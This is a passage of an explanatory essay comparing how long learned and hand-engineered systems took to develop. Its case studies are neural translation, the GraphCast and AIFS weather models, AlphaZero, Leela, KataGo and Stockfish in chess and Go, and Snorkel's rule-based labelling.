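| Chinese to English | 60% | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 |
| English to Chinese | 58% | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 |

The human translations scored well below the perfect score of 6. Measured against a perfect score instead of the human score, the new system closed only 25% to 49% of the gap. The raters also made mistakes, sometimes because they didn't fully understand the sentence. One gave full marks to a French sentence that had grammatical mistakes and changed the original meaning.

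The neural system's mistakes could be harder to spot because it wrote fluently. It translated a sentence about events that had "unnerved" foreign investors into good French saying that the events had attracted them. The test also used single sentences, which are easier to translate than long documents. Even so, the new system beat the old one in all six translation directions, so the improvement is not in much doubt. The claim of near-human quality is weaker, and Schuster complained to Lewis-Kraus about headlines that called the translations indistinguishable from people's.

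Human ratings also kept the team from optimising the wrong measure. Wu and colleagues tried a further stage of reinforcement learning with a reward based on the BLEU score. It took about three days and raised the score of their best English-to-French system from 40.35 to 41.16. With only automatic scoring, they would have counted this as progress, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this stage out of the tests on Google's own data.

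### How a physics-based model forecasts the weather

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is an intergovernmental organisation that supplies forecasts to 35 countries. Each forecast from its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Measurements alone can't provide this estimate because they leave gaps over oceans and at many altitudes. ECMWF therefore takes a recent short forecast, which covers the whole globe, and corrects it with about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations. Forecasters call this step data assimilation and its result an analysis.

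The IFS then divides the atmosphere into a grid with points about 9 km apart and uses the laws of physics to calculate how wind, temperature, pressure and moisture will change at each point. It repeats the calculation in short time steps until the end of the forecast. According to *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), a ten-day forecast takes around an hour on a supercomputer.

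Specialists improve such a model by writing better equations and approximations, or by running it on a finer grid with a larger computer. They can use decades of weather records to find where the model goes wrong, but the model can't learn from those records by itself. This work continues. *Jelentősen javul a középtávú időjárás-előrejelzés néhány új fejlesztésnek köszönhetően*, a May 2026 article on the Hungarian news site Qubit, reported that ECMWF had reworked how the IFS represents the rising air that produces thunderstorms and sudden downpours, which are hard to forecast because they form over small areas.

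### Learning the next six hours from ERA5

ERA5 is a *reanalysis*, an archive that ECMWF made by running one version of its data-assimilation system over observations from past decades. It estimates the state of the entire global atmosphere at every moment it covers, even where nobody took a measurement. ECMWF launched it in 2016 as a record of the climate.

GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, learned to forecast from this archive. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead:

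predicted x(t + 6 h) = F(x(t), x(t − 6 h))

Here x is the state of the atmosphere and F is the network. Each state covers about a million points on a grid with a spacing of about 28 km at the equator. Each point has 227 values, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for a total of 236 million. Training compares the prediction with ERA5's state for that time and adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared error. To forecast ten days ahead, the network runs 40 times, each time using its own last two states as input. Small errors build up over these runs, so Lam and colleagues gradually lengthened the training forecasts from six hours to three days.

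Google DeepMind trained its GraphCast forecasting network on data from the ERA5 weather archive for 1979 to 2017, about 57,000 atmospheric states at six-hour intervals. Training took roughly four weeks on 32 of Google's tensor processing units. The network produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one of these units.

The labels thus came from the hand-engineered system that GraphCast was competing with, much as Stockfish's programmers trained a chess network on evaluations from Stockfish itself. GraphCast can outperform that system because the labels are analyses, not forecasts. When the IFS forecasts the weather at noon for six that evening, it can't use the evening's measurements, but ERA5's estimate for that evening includes them. In *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power*, Jacobs writes that Daryl Kleist of the US National Oceanic and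 Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs similar networks, credits analysis data with "much of the gain in skill".

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's best single forecast at the time, on weather from 2018, which was not in GraphCast's training data. They tested 69 quantities at 20 forecast lengths, or 1,380 targets, and GraphCast was more accurate on 90.3% of them. Most of the targets on which it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in its training. Excluding the two highest levels tested, GraphCast was significantly better on 99.7% of the remaining targets. Its forecasts of tropical cyclone tracks were also significantly more accurate between 18 hours and 4.75 days ahead.

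The comparison excluded rain because ERA5's rainfall estimates have known biases, so the archive's weaknesses also limited what the team could test. But the archive made evaluation very fast. One processor could produce the roughly 730 forecasts in the 2018 comparison in about 12 hours, at under a minute each. Boston Dynamics needs weeks with a fleet of robots to see whether a new walking controller falls less often, because it can't rerun past walks with the new controller.

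### Twenty months from start to operational forecasts

GraphCast followed several years of research elsewhere. In *AI models at ECMWF*, Chantry (2023) starts his history of the field in 2018, when two ECMWF researchers used ERA5 data on a coarse grid of about 500 km to predict air pressure patterns. A public benchmark followed in 2020. In 2022, Ryan Keisler, NVIDIA, Huawei and Google DeepMind all presented global forecasting networks, and by the end of that year the best of them rivalled ECMWF's own model.

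ECMWF began building its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), in summer 2023. It put a first version online on 13 October, when AIFS was "barely a few months old" (ECMWF, 2023). The team borrowed freely from published designs, including GraphCast. The first version had a coarse grid of about 100 km and didn't forecast rain. A second version in January 2024 reduced the grid spacing to a quarter of a degree, about 28 km (ECMWF, *European met services pool resources to intensify use of AI*, 2024).

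AIFS became part of the operational service on 25 February 2025, about 20 months after the project began and 16 months after the first public version. Before then, the team had added features in consultation with ECMWF's member states. Operational status also required support around the clock. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast.

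Rain shows what kind of work remained after the first prototype. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, explain that the version before the operational one often predicted negative rainfall. It also produced too much drizzle and too little heavy rain, and sometimes more convective rain (the kind that falls from rising air) than total rain. They fixed the impossible values with two simple rules in the network's last layer:

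total rain = max(0, raw output)

convective rain = total rain × a fraction between 0 and 1

The first rule turns every negative value into "no rain". Both rules were active during training, so the network no longer had to output exactly zero for every dry place, and its rain forecasts improved substantially. People had supplied a fact about rain that the network had not reliably learned from more than 40 years of data. ECMWF still had to release a corrected version in August 2025 because of another problem with rain.

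The full training of this version took about three days, first on ERA5 from 1979 to 2022 and then on the IFS's own analyses from 2016 to 2022. Twenty such runs, one after another, would take only about two of the 20 months. Chantry puts the resources for ECMWF's machine-learning project at about 15 full-time posts, so the team was not small.

### Learned forecasting in late 2026

ECMWF runs its learned and physics-based models side by side. Since July 2025, the learned service has included an *ensemble*, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that shows how uncertain the weather is (ECMWF, 2025). The ensemble is up to 20% more accurate than the physics-based one on many measures, but its grid is coarser (31 km compared with 9 km). An upgrade in May 2026 added learned forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover. *AIFS-SUBS* (Snell, 2026) describes experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.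 In the United States, NOAA has put three learned or partly learned models into operation, one of which needs 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent.

Extreme weather remains a weak point, partly because of how the networks learn. Suppose that 40 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances. A forecast that picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if right and 40² + 40² = 3,200 if wrong, an average of 1,600. A forecast of 20 mm for both towns always has a total of 20² + 20² = 800. Training to minimise squared error therefore favours the second forecast, although 20 mm can't fall on both towns. The effect grows as forecasts look further ahead, because the location of the rain becomes less certain.

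Lam and colleagues tested whether GraphCast beat the physics-based model only because of this blurring. They blurred both models' forecasts by whatever amount gave each the best score, and GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of the targets. Its advantage is therefore mostly real, but someone who needs to know whether a river will flood may still prefer the sharper forecast. AIFS's developers found that its pre-operational version forecast more than 10 mm of rain too rarely in Europe, and the first version underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones. The coarser grid contributes to both problems.

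Moldovan and colleagues argue that learned weather models can still make useful predictions of extreme events. GraphCast's cyclone tracks support this, although they show a storm's path and not its strength. Ensembles should help with strength. ECMWF trains its learned ensemble with a score for the whole set of forecasts, which should make it less likely to average two possible storms into one weak one. Much of this evidence comes from the organisations that build the models, and NOAA was still working on the hurricane forecasts from its own learned models when it launched them.

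AIFS also needs the hand-engineered system every day, because each forecast starts from an IFS analysis. ECMWF is testing a way to avoid this, called AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction). ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes it as a version of AIFS that trains only on observations, without a reanalysis. Later measurements serve as the labels, so the physics-based model isn't needed to produce them. To start a forecast, AI-DOP processes the latest 30 hours of measurements in six-hour blocks, and it can produce a result within minutes of new data arriving. It is still a prototype and uses only some of the available observations.

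### Counting the cost of the archive

In both cases, most of the examples and labels existed before the project began. People had translated the sentences, and a hand-engineered weather model had turned scattered measurements into complete maps. In the formula for development time, labelling took almost no time and collection was mostly a matter of preparing data that someone already had. How long the projects took depends on whether the earlier work counts:

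| Counted from | Google's neural translation, to November 2016 | AIFS, to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | 9 months | About 20 months |
| Early research on the method | 26 months (from Le's 2014 paper) | About 7 years (from the 2018 study) |
| Launch of the service or archive behind the data | About 10 years | About 9 years |

The last row still favors the learned systems because it leaves out some of the earlier work that produced their data. The Canadian Parliament was publishing in two languages long before 2006, and ERA5 depends on decades of work on the IFS and on weather satellites.

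No company could have quickly commissioned an archive like Google's. The public English-to-French collection that Wu and colleagues used has 36 million sentence pairs. At 125 sentences a day and 250 working days a year, one translator would need about 1,150 years to produce it, and a thousand translators would need nearly 14 months. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times as large for each language pair. Volunteers had contributed some of that text over the ten years that Google ran the system it was about to replace.

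Once someone has paid for an archive, everyone can reuse it, and ERA5 is a good example. Chantry estimates its computing cost at $7.4 million, compared with about $90 for one ten-day HRES forecast and less than a cent for one from Huawei's network. If each learned forecast saves $90, about 82,000 forecasts would cover the cost of ERA5. A service that makes four single forecasts a day would take 56 years to make that many, but one that runs 51 forecasts four times a day would take only about 13 months, assuming each forecast replaces one that costs as much as HRES. These figures leave out salaries, satellites and the cost of training. But ECMWF made ERA5 for climate research anyway, and Huawei, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind all used it instead of making their own.

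Reusing an archive spreads its cost over many projects, but the first project still has to wait for the archive to be built. If ten teams share ERA5, each can count a tenth of its cost, but none could train on it before it existed. The forecast of "months" therefore holds for a team that already has access to a large archive suited to its task. A team without one may spend years collecting data first, even if training is quick.

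A fair comparison of development times also depends on whether the hand-engineered system needed the same archive. In translation it did, because its phrase table was also built from translated texts. The archive can therefore be left out of both development times, and the neural system's nine months compare well with a decade of slower gains, though the neural system also benefited from earlier research. In weather forecasting, the IFS could forecast without ERA5, but producing ERA5 required a physics-based model. Saying that AIFS replaced decades of engineering in 20 months therefore ignores its dependence on that engineering.

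Some of the engineering work behind learned forecasts must continue after they enter service. When AIFS went into service, ECMWF acknowledged that the system still depended on traditional forecasting for both its training data and its starting conditions. Without the IFS's data assimilation, which ECMWF has to maintain, AIFS would have no starting conditions for new forecasts. AI-DOP may eventually remove that dependence, but it would still need a long record of measurements, and people would still have to keep the satellites and weather stations running.

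ECMWF is now producing the archive's successor, ERA6, which will cover more than 75 years. According to ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026), production had begun by August 2026, and the first part, covering 2007 onwards, should appear towards the end of 2027. Teams that want to train on ERA6 will therefore wait more than a year for the first data, although AIFS, at its present size, could be trained on them in a few days.

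## Chess and Go: hand-written evaluation and self-play

A program that learns chess or Go can generate its own training data by playing against itself and recording who won, whereas Google Translate's engineers and Europe's weather forecasters relied on archives that other people had spent years building. Automated data collection and labelling therefore work best in board games. The best-known claim of fast development came in December 2017, when the AI laboratory DeepMind, a sister company of Google, reported that its program AlphaZero had started with only the rules of chess and overtaken one of the strongest hand-written programs in four hours.

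### How a classical chess program chooses a move

A classical chess program combines a search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies, with an evaluation function, which estimates how good the resulting positions are. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the first AlphaZero paper, describe both parts of Stockfish, a free program that won the main computer championship in 2016. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum:

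v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

Here s is the position, and each φ is a feature that chess experts considered worth measuring, such as the pieces left on the board, the pawn structure or king safety. Each w is a weight that developers set partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. To use invented numbers, if a player is a knight ahead (+3) but has a weak pawn (−0.2) and an exposed king (−0.6), the position's evaluation for that player is 2.2.

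This sum is misleading halfway through an exchange of pieces, so the program plays out any pending captures before it evaluates a position. It then works backwards from the evaluated positions, assuming each player will choose their best move.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip much of the search. Suppose the program has found a move that leads to an even game at worst. If it then finds that one reply to a second move wins its queen, it can drop that move without looking at the other replies. Pruning works best when the program examines strong moves first, so programmers wrote many rules for ordering moves and for deciding which lines to search more deeply. They also added a book of openings and a table of solved endgames.

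### Twelve years to Deep Blue and a decade of patches

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had much the same design. Feng-hsiung Hsu began work on its first predecessor in 1985 as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, and IBM hired him in 1989. Deep Blue lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 and won the second in May 1997. The project took about twelve years, but Hsu and his colleagues spent much of that time designing special chips, so only part of it went into the evaluation function.

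Stockfish's programmers released the first version in 2008, based on a program from 2004. Since early 2013 they have tested changes with Fishtest. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, a developer submits a change, and volunteers' computers play the new version against the current one, often for tens of thousands of games. The developers keep the change only if the results are statistically convincing. By June 2018, 1,130 testers and 162 developers had taken part, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

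Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player with a lead of d points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%. Stockfish 11, from January 2020, was the last release with only a hand-written evaluation, and its developers rated it 150 points above the 2016 version that played AlphaZero. With all those volunteers, manual development was therefore adding about 50 points a year.

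### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero replaces the evaluation function and the rules for ordering moves with a single neural network, which has two outputs for each position s:

(p, v) = f(s)

The first output, p, gives each move a probability of being the one to play. The second, v, predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

The program uses these outputs in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores one line of play at a time. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

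V + k × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average evaluation of the lines already explored after the move, and P is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of lines explored from the position, and n is the number of those that began with the move. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives this formula for a later program of the same kind, with k set to 1.1.

Suppose the program has explored 100 lines. Move A has a V of 0.10 and a P of 0.5, and 80 of the lines began with it, so it scores 0.10 + 1.1 × 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.17. Move B looks worse, with a V of 0 and a P of 0.1, but only four lines began with it. It scores 1.1 × 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.22, so the program explores B next. The formula directs most of the search to promising moves and some of it to moves the program has rarely tried.

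During training, AlphaZero explored 800 lines for every move and played both sides of each game. When a game ended, the rules of chess determined the result z, which was −1, 0 or +1. Every position in the game then had two labels that no person had supplied: the result, and the share π of the search that had gone to each move. Training adjusted the network's weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

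plus a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large. If the network predicted 0.6 for a player who went on to lose, the first term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, compared with 0.16 if the player won. The second part is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the shares π. Because the search has looked ahead, its preferred moves are usually better than the network's first guess. Training brings the first guess closer to them, and a search with the improved network then finds better moves still.

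AlphaZero's network started with random weights and trained for nine hours, playing 44 million games against itself. It overtook Stockfish after four hours. Silver and colleagues then ran a 100-game match between the fully trained AlphaZero and Stockfish, with a minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, although it searched only 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

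A score of 64 out of 100 corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. DeepMind's full paper, published a year later, included a longer match in which the programs managed their own time. A contributor to the forum thread *Did 32585 outperform Alpha Zero at TCEC?* (2019) gives the result as 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses for AlphaZero, which is a lead of only about 50 points. AlphaZero was clearly better than the hand-written program, but by a small margin. Stockfish 11's gain of 150 points was larger than either lead, so manual development may have caught up with the 2017 AlphaZero by early 2020, though ratings from different matches and computers are not strictly comparable.

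### What the four hours leave out

DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Overtaking Stockfish took four hours on these 5,064 chips, or 20,256 processor-hours, which would be about 2.3 years on a single chip. The full nine hours took 45,576 processor-hours, or 5.2 years. Self-play is easy to divide among many computers because each game is independent, so DeepMind could finish sooner by spending more on hardware, much as Google Translate's team did by running experiments in parallel.

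The four hours also exclude the time spent inventing the method. Members of the team presented a network for choosing Go moves at a conference in 2015. In January 2016, *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) introduced a Go program that learned from human games and then from self-play. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, learned without human games, and AlphaZero extended that method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The chess result therefore followed at least two and a half years of work on Go.

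DeepMind had tuned the settings of AlphaGo Zero's search with an automatic procedure, and Silver and colleagues reused them in AlphaZero for all three games, changing only the amount of random noise in the choice of moves. In the formula for development time, much of the set-up and many of the cycles were therefore done before AlphaZero's training began. The four hours are part of one training run, T, near the end of a project that had lasted years.

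Other researchers had been trying for much longer to make programs learn chess. NeuroChess, from 1995, fed 175 hand-designed features into a network and won 13% of its games against GnuChess, an ordinary program of the time. In 2015 Matthew Lai's Giraffe reached about the level of an international master through self-play, and Lai later worked on AlphaZero.

DeepMind's project was several times faster than Deep Blue's, even including the work on Go. DeepMind saved the most time on each additional game. AlphaZero overtook Elmo, a champion shogi program, in less than two hours of training, using the same algorithm and nearly the same settings as for other games. Programmers of classical shogi engines had needed years to write and tune evaluation functions. Once the general method existed, the forecast of very fast development was close to correct for another board game.

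### Leela Chess Zero needed over a year

A volunteer project took longer to reach the same result without DeepMind's computers and experience. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer who had written Fishtest, and other programmers announced Leela Chess Zero in January 2018, five weeks after DeepMind's first paper. They adapted an existing Go program, Leela Zero, and asked volunteers to generate games on their own computers. *Leela Chess Zero*, a 2018 article from the chess news site ChessBase, describes a slow start while the project built its tools and word spread. In its first championship, that April, Leela lost 25 of 28 games and won only one, when the opposing program crashed.

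The volunteers also had to guess details that DeepMind had not published. When the full paper appeared in December 2018, Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) listed the differences between the two systems. The developers had kept the number k in the search formula constant, but AlphaZero increased it during the search. AlphaZero had made random moves only in the first 15 moves of each training game, whereas Leela had made them throughout. The developers thought this had trained Leela to evaluate positions as if its opponents would blunder, and so to overrate drawn endgames.

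The developers had to train a new network to correct such mistakes. The project's blog describes one long run as a repeat of an earlier one "without the bugs". According to Leela Chess Zero, another run used a k of 5.0, a value that "had never really worked".

In April 2019 Leela became the first neural-network program to win Chess.com's computer championship, as Pete reported in *Lc0 Wins Computer Chess Championship, Makes History*. The following month it beat Stockfish 53½ to 46½ in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading tournament for chess programs, according to the tournament report *TCEC15*. That was nearly 17 months after the announcement, about 3,000 times AlphaZero's four hours.

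That comparison slightly understates Leela's progress, because Stockfish had improved since AlphaZero played it. Leela may have reached AlphaZero's level earlier. Users were already arguing about this in January 2019, and one pointed out that only a direct match could settle it. A year to 17 months is a reasonable estimate of how long it took to match AlphaZero, for a group that started with a published method and a working Go program. Part of the delay came from having fewer processors. The volunteers would need about six weeks to play AlphaZero's 44 million games even at the rate they had reached by 2025, about a million games a day.

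### KataGo made training cheaper

David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, modified AlphaZero's training method so that it needed less computation in Go. His program KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, with about a fiftieth of the computation.

| Training run | Processors | Elapsed time | Total computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess | 5,064 TPUs | 9 hours | 5.2 TPU-years |
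| AlphaZero, Go | 5,000 TPUs | Several days | About 41 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 graphics cards | 13 to 14 days | About 74 card-years |
| KataGo, first main run | About 27 graphics cards | 19 days | About 1.4 card-years |

KataGo's training run used far less computation than ELF's but took several days longer, because Wu used the saving to train on fewer processors instead of finishing sooner. People with a single graphics card have used his code to train programs to strong amateur level in days.

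Much of the gain came from getting more information out of each game. A game of Go has many moves but only one result, so the network learns slowly which positions are winning. KataGo therefore searched thoroughly on only a quarter of its turns and moved quickly on the rest, which produced more finished games with the same amount of computing. Wu also trained the network to predict who would own each of the 361 points on a 19-by-19 board at the end of the game, so it could learn where it had misjudged a position, not only that it had lost.

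This second idea required a person to know how Go is scored. Wu also gave the network some hand-designed information about the position, which still helped it learn significantly faster. AlphaZero had shown that self-play could succeed without such knowledge, but engineers who supply it can save a good deal of computing. The savings may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the best division of computing between playing more games and searching more positions may differ between Go and chess.

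KataGo's developers later used far more computing to make the program stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's latest networks at over 15,000 card-days, compared with 513 for the run that overtook ELF. Reaching a fixed standard of play had come to require much less computing, but training the best available program took 29 times as much as that earlier run.

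### Stockfish replaces its hand-written evaluation

Stockfish's developers found a quicker way to benefit from learning. They kept their search and replaced only the evaluation function, using NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), which Yu Nasu had invented for computer shogi in 2018. A chess move changes only a few squares, so the program recalculates only the affected part of the network. This makes NNUE fast enough for a search that examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary processor.

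According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the network on labels from Stockfish itself, which evaluated millions of positions after a search of moderate depth. The network learned to estimate without searching what the old program could find only by looking several moves ahead. When the developers put the network back into the search, the program could look further ahead from these better estimates, so the new Stockfish could surpass the version that had labelled its data.

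Stockfish's developers adopted NNUE, a neural network that evaluates positions, on 6 August 2020. In a test of 60,000 games against the version with the hand-written evaluation, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543, a gain of 93 Elo points. A second test, with more time and processors, showed a gain of 89 points. At about 50 points a year, the developers would have needed nearly two years to gain as much by hand. One member of the TalkChess forum guessed three years in a 2020 thread, *SPCC*. Stockfish 12 followed in September and was about 130 points stronger than its predecessor, according to Doggers in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*.

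Stockfish kept its hand-written evaluation, which experts had refined since 2008, for three years after the first successful network. *Stockfish NNUE* describes a mixed version, also from August 2020, that used the network when the two sides had roughly equal material and the faster hand-written function otherwise. This gained about 20 points. The developers deleted the hand-written function in mid-2023, when it was about 250 points weaker than the network, according to the Stockfish documentation quoted in *SF wiki exploration*. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it.

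NNUE depended on a strong hand-written engine for its training labels, just as ECMWF's learned forecasts depend on its physics-based model. The developers later gained another source of labels by working with Leela's team, and they credited this collaboration with part of the improvement in Stockfish 14.

Manual development also continued after the change. For version 15, in 2022, Stockfish's developers tested nearly 13,000 changes to the network's design and the search and kept the best 200. Volunteers played roughly a billion test games in a year. These changes added 36 points. In September 2026, Stockfish 19 added up to 44 more.

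Stockfish, which combines a largely hand-written search with a learned evaluation, has proved stronger than Leela, which copies AlphaZero more closely. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists six Stockfish victories over Leela in championship finals between 2022 and 2025. Stockfish won again in April 2026, against a program called Reckless. For a team with a good hand-engineered system, replacing the part that is hardest to write with a learned one may be faster and better than starting again.

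### When experts expected a computer to win at Go

In chess, the two methods competed for years, but in Go nobody built a hand-written program that could challenge the best players. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that Go is so subtle that scientists never found rules of thumb that worked well enough. The winner of the 1994 world championship for Go programs lost all three games to young players, even with a handicap of 15 extra stones at the start.

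Go programs improved considerably after 2006, when Rémi Coulom devised Monte Carlo tree search. His version had no neural network and evaluated a position by playing many games from it with largely random moves. In *Go-bot, go*, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) hoped that randomness would eventually let computers master Go, but the best human players still beat the programs at that time.

In 2014 the journalist Alan Levinovitz asked Coulom when a computer would beat a top player without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom replied, and added that he did not like to make predictions. Wired published the interview on 12 May, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014). AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016, 22 months after the interview appeared, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of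 his generation, by four games to one.

Hsu, the designer of Deep Blue, had made a similar forecast in 2007. Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go* quotes his complaint that Go programs still couldn't beat good human players, but he expected one to reach world-champion strength within ten years. AlphaGo arrived in nine, though it didn't win by fast, exhaustive search like Deep Blue's, as he had predicted.

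Coulom knew the existing programs as well as anyone, and ten years was a sensible estimate given their rate of progress. Progress sped up when DeepMind combined his search method with networks that could suggest moves and evaluate positions. His forecast shows that experts can be far too cautious when a new method arrives, but it is weak evidence about expert forecasts in general because he gave it offhand and immediately qualified it.

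### Why games suit self-play

Chess and Go have exact rules that fit in a short program. Silver and colleagues gave these rules to AlphaZero, which used them to find the legal moves, follow each line of play and recognise the end of a game. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in 2019, learned to plan without using the rules in its search, but the rules still governed its training games and determined who won.

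Simulated chess is identical to real chess, so AlphaZero could use the skills it learned in training unchanged in tournament games. Its developers avoided the mismatch between simulator and hardware that slows work on walking robots. Each training move took about 40 milliseconds, and a bad move could not damage any equipment.

A chess program needs only the result of the game as its score, so the score needs no tuning, unlike a walking robot's reward function. The result also makes evaluation automatic, because a developer can let two versions play each other overnight and count the wins. C, L and most of E in the formula therefore need very little human work for a board game, and V is small because nobody is hurt if the program loses.

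A program that wins nearly every game can still have serious weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs that beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, after being trained specifically to exploit it. KataGo had played millions of games against itself without learning to defend against their strategies.

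## Automatic labelling: text classifiers at Google and driving video at Tesla

AlphaZero's developers got their labels from the rules of chess, but no such rules determine whether a web page is about bicycles, or where the lanes run through a wet junction at night. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018), an account of text classifiers at Google, explains why getting these labels from people is slow. A company has to write instructions that cover many odd cases, train people to follow them, and then sometimes wait months for the labels. Driving needs even more labels. The driverless-car company Motional released five hours of driving data in which people had marked 1.4 million objects, about 280,000 per hour.

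### Ways to label without hand work

An expert can write rules for labelling text. For example, a rule can label a sentence as reporting that a chemical causes a disease if the word "causes" appears between their names. Such a rule is sometimes wrong and leaves most sentences unlabelled, but a computer can apply it to a million sentences quickly.

A model that is too slow or expensive for the finished product can label data for a faster one. Stockfish's developers did this when they trained a network on evaluations from a deeper search. Google's engineers labelled data with language-processing models that cost too much to run on everything people submit to Google.

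Engineers can use data from one sensor to label data from another. Small aircraft typically broadcast their position by radio. Acubed's *Automatic Data Labeling Strategies for Vision-Based Machine Learning and AI* explains that engineers can use these broadcasts to look up which aircraft should have been visible when an onboard camera took a picture. Acubed is an Airbus innovation centre, and its Wayfinder project was developing software to land aircraft by camera.

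A program can also use later recordings to label earlier ones, because they often reveal what the earlier ones showed. In *Adaptive Road Following using Self-Supervised Learning and Reverse Optical Flow*, Lieb, Lookingbill and Thrun (2005) assumed that a car driving in the Mojave Desert was currently on the road. Their program found that patch of road in pictures the car had taken while approaching it, which gave the program examples of what the road looks like from a distance.

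### Combining rules that disagree

Several rules will often give different answers for the same example. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, describe a Stanford system that combines them by weighted vote. Each rule λ gives +1 for yes, −1 for no or 0 for no answer, and the system adds up

score = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + w₃λ₃

If a rule is right in a share a of the cases it answers, its weight should be

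w = ln(a / (1 − a))

The probability that the true answer is yes is then 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), if the rules make their mistakes independently and yes and no were equally likely to begin with.

In an invented example, three rules are used to decide whether a sentence describes two people as married. Rule A looks for phrases such as "his wife" and is right 90% of the time. Rule B compares surnames and rule C checks whether the article mentions a wedding, and each is right 60% of the time. Their weights are 2.20, 0.405 and 0.405. For one sentence, A gives yes while B and C give no, so the score is 2.20 − 0.405 − 0.405 = 1.39, and the label is yes with a probability of 80%. A majority vote would have given no. The classifier trains on the 80% probability instead of a plain yes, so doubtful labels have less influence.

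Nobody has told the system how accurate the rules are, but it can work this out from how often they agree. Two independent rules with accuracies a and b agree in a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of cases. Rule A therefore agrees with B 58% of the time and with C 58% of the time, while B and C agree 52% of the time. Doubling each share and subtracting 1 gives 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, which are the products of the rules' values of 2a − 1. For rule A,

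(2a − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64

and so a = 0.9. Snorkel uses a more general statistical fit that copes with many rules and missing answers, but it relies on the same pattern of agreement.

This calculation is badly inaccurate when rules share their mistakes. Ratner and colleagues describe an extreme case with five rules that always give the same answer as each other, which is right half the time, and five independent rules that are right 99% of the time. The calculation would score the five identical rules as perfect and the independent ones as no better than chance. Snorkel therefore also checks for rules that agree suspiciously often and corrects for them.

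The classifier trained on these labels can go beyond the rules. None of the 33 rules for one medical task gave an answer for a sentence about muscle weakness after a dose of magnesium, but a network trained on the other sentences classified it correctly. On that task, the combined rules had an F1 score of 38.5, the network 45.3, and a network trained on hand labels 47.3. (F1 runs from 0 to 100, and both false alarms and missed cases lower it.)

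### Writing rules compared with seven hours of labelling

Ratner and colleagues tested the method at a workshop for 15 biomedical researchers, one of whom declined to write rules. All could program, but more than half had never extracted information from text. On the first day they had 4.5 hours of instruction and spent 2.5 hours writing rules to find married couples in news articles.

For comparison, the team used labels from paid online workers instead of a second group of researchers. The workers labelled the same kind of sentence, taking an average of ten seconds per label. The team divided these labels into 15 sets of about 2,500, each representing seven hours of labelling.

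| F1 score | Trained on rules | Trained on seven hours of hand labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 30.4 | 20.9 |
| Best | 48.7 | 29.5 |
| Worst | 12.0 | 11.7 |

The averages differ by 45%, and eight of the researchers matched or beat the hand-labelled classifiers. Ratner and colleagues say that the researchers built models 2.8 times as fast. That figure matches 7 hours divided by 2.5 hours, which leaves out the time spent learning Snorkel. With that time included, a newcomer took the same seven hours to get a better classifier, and would be faster only on the next project.

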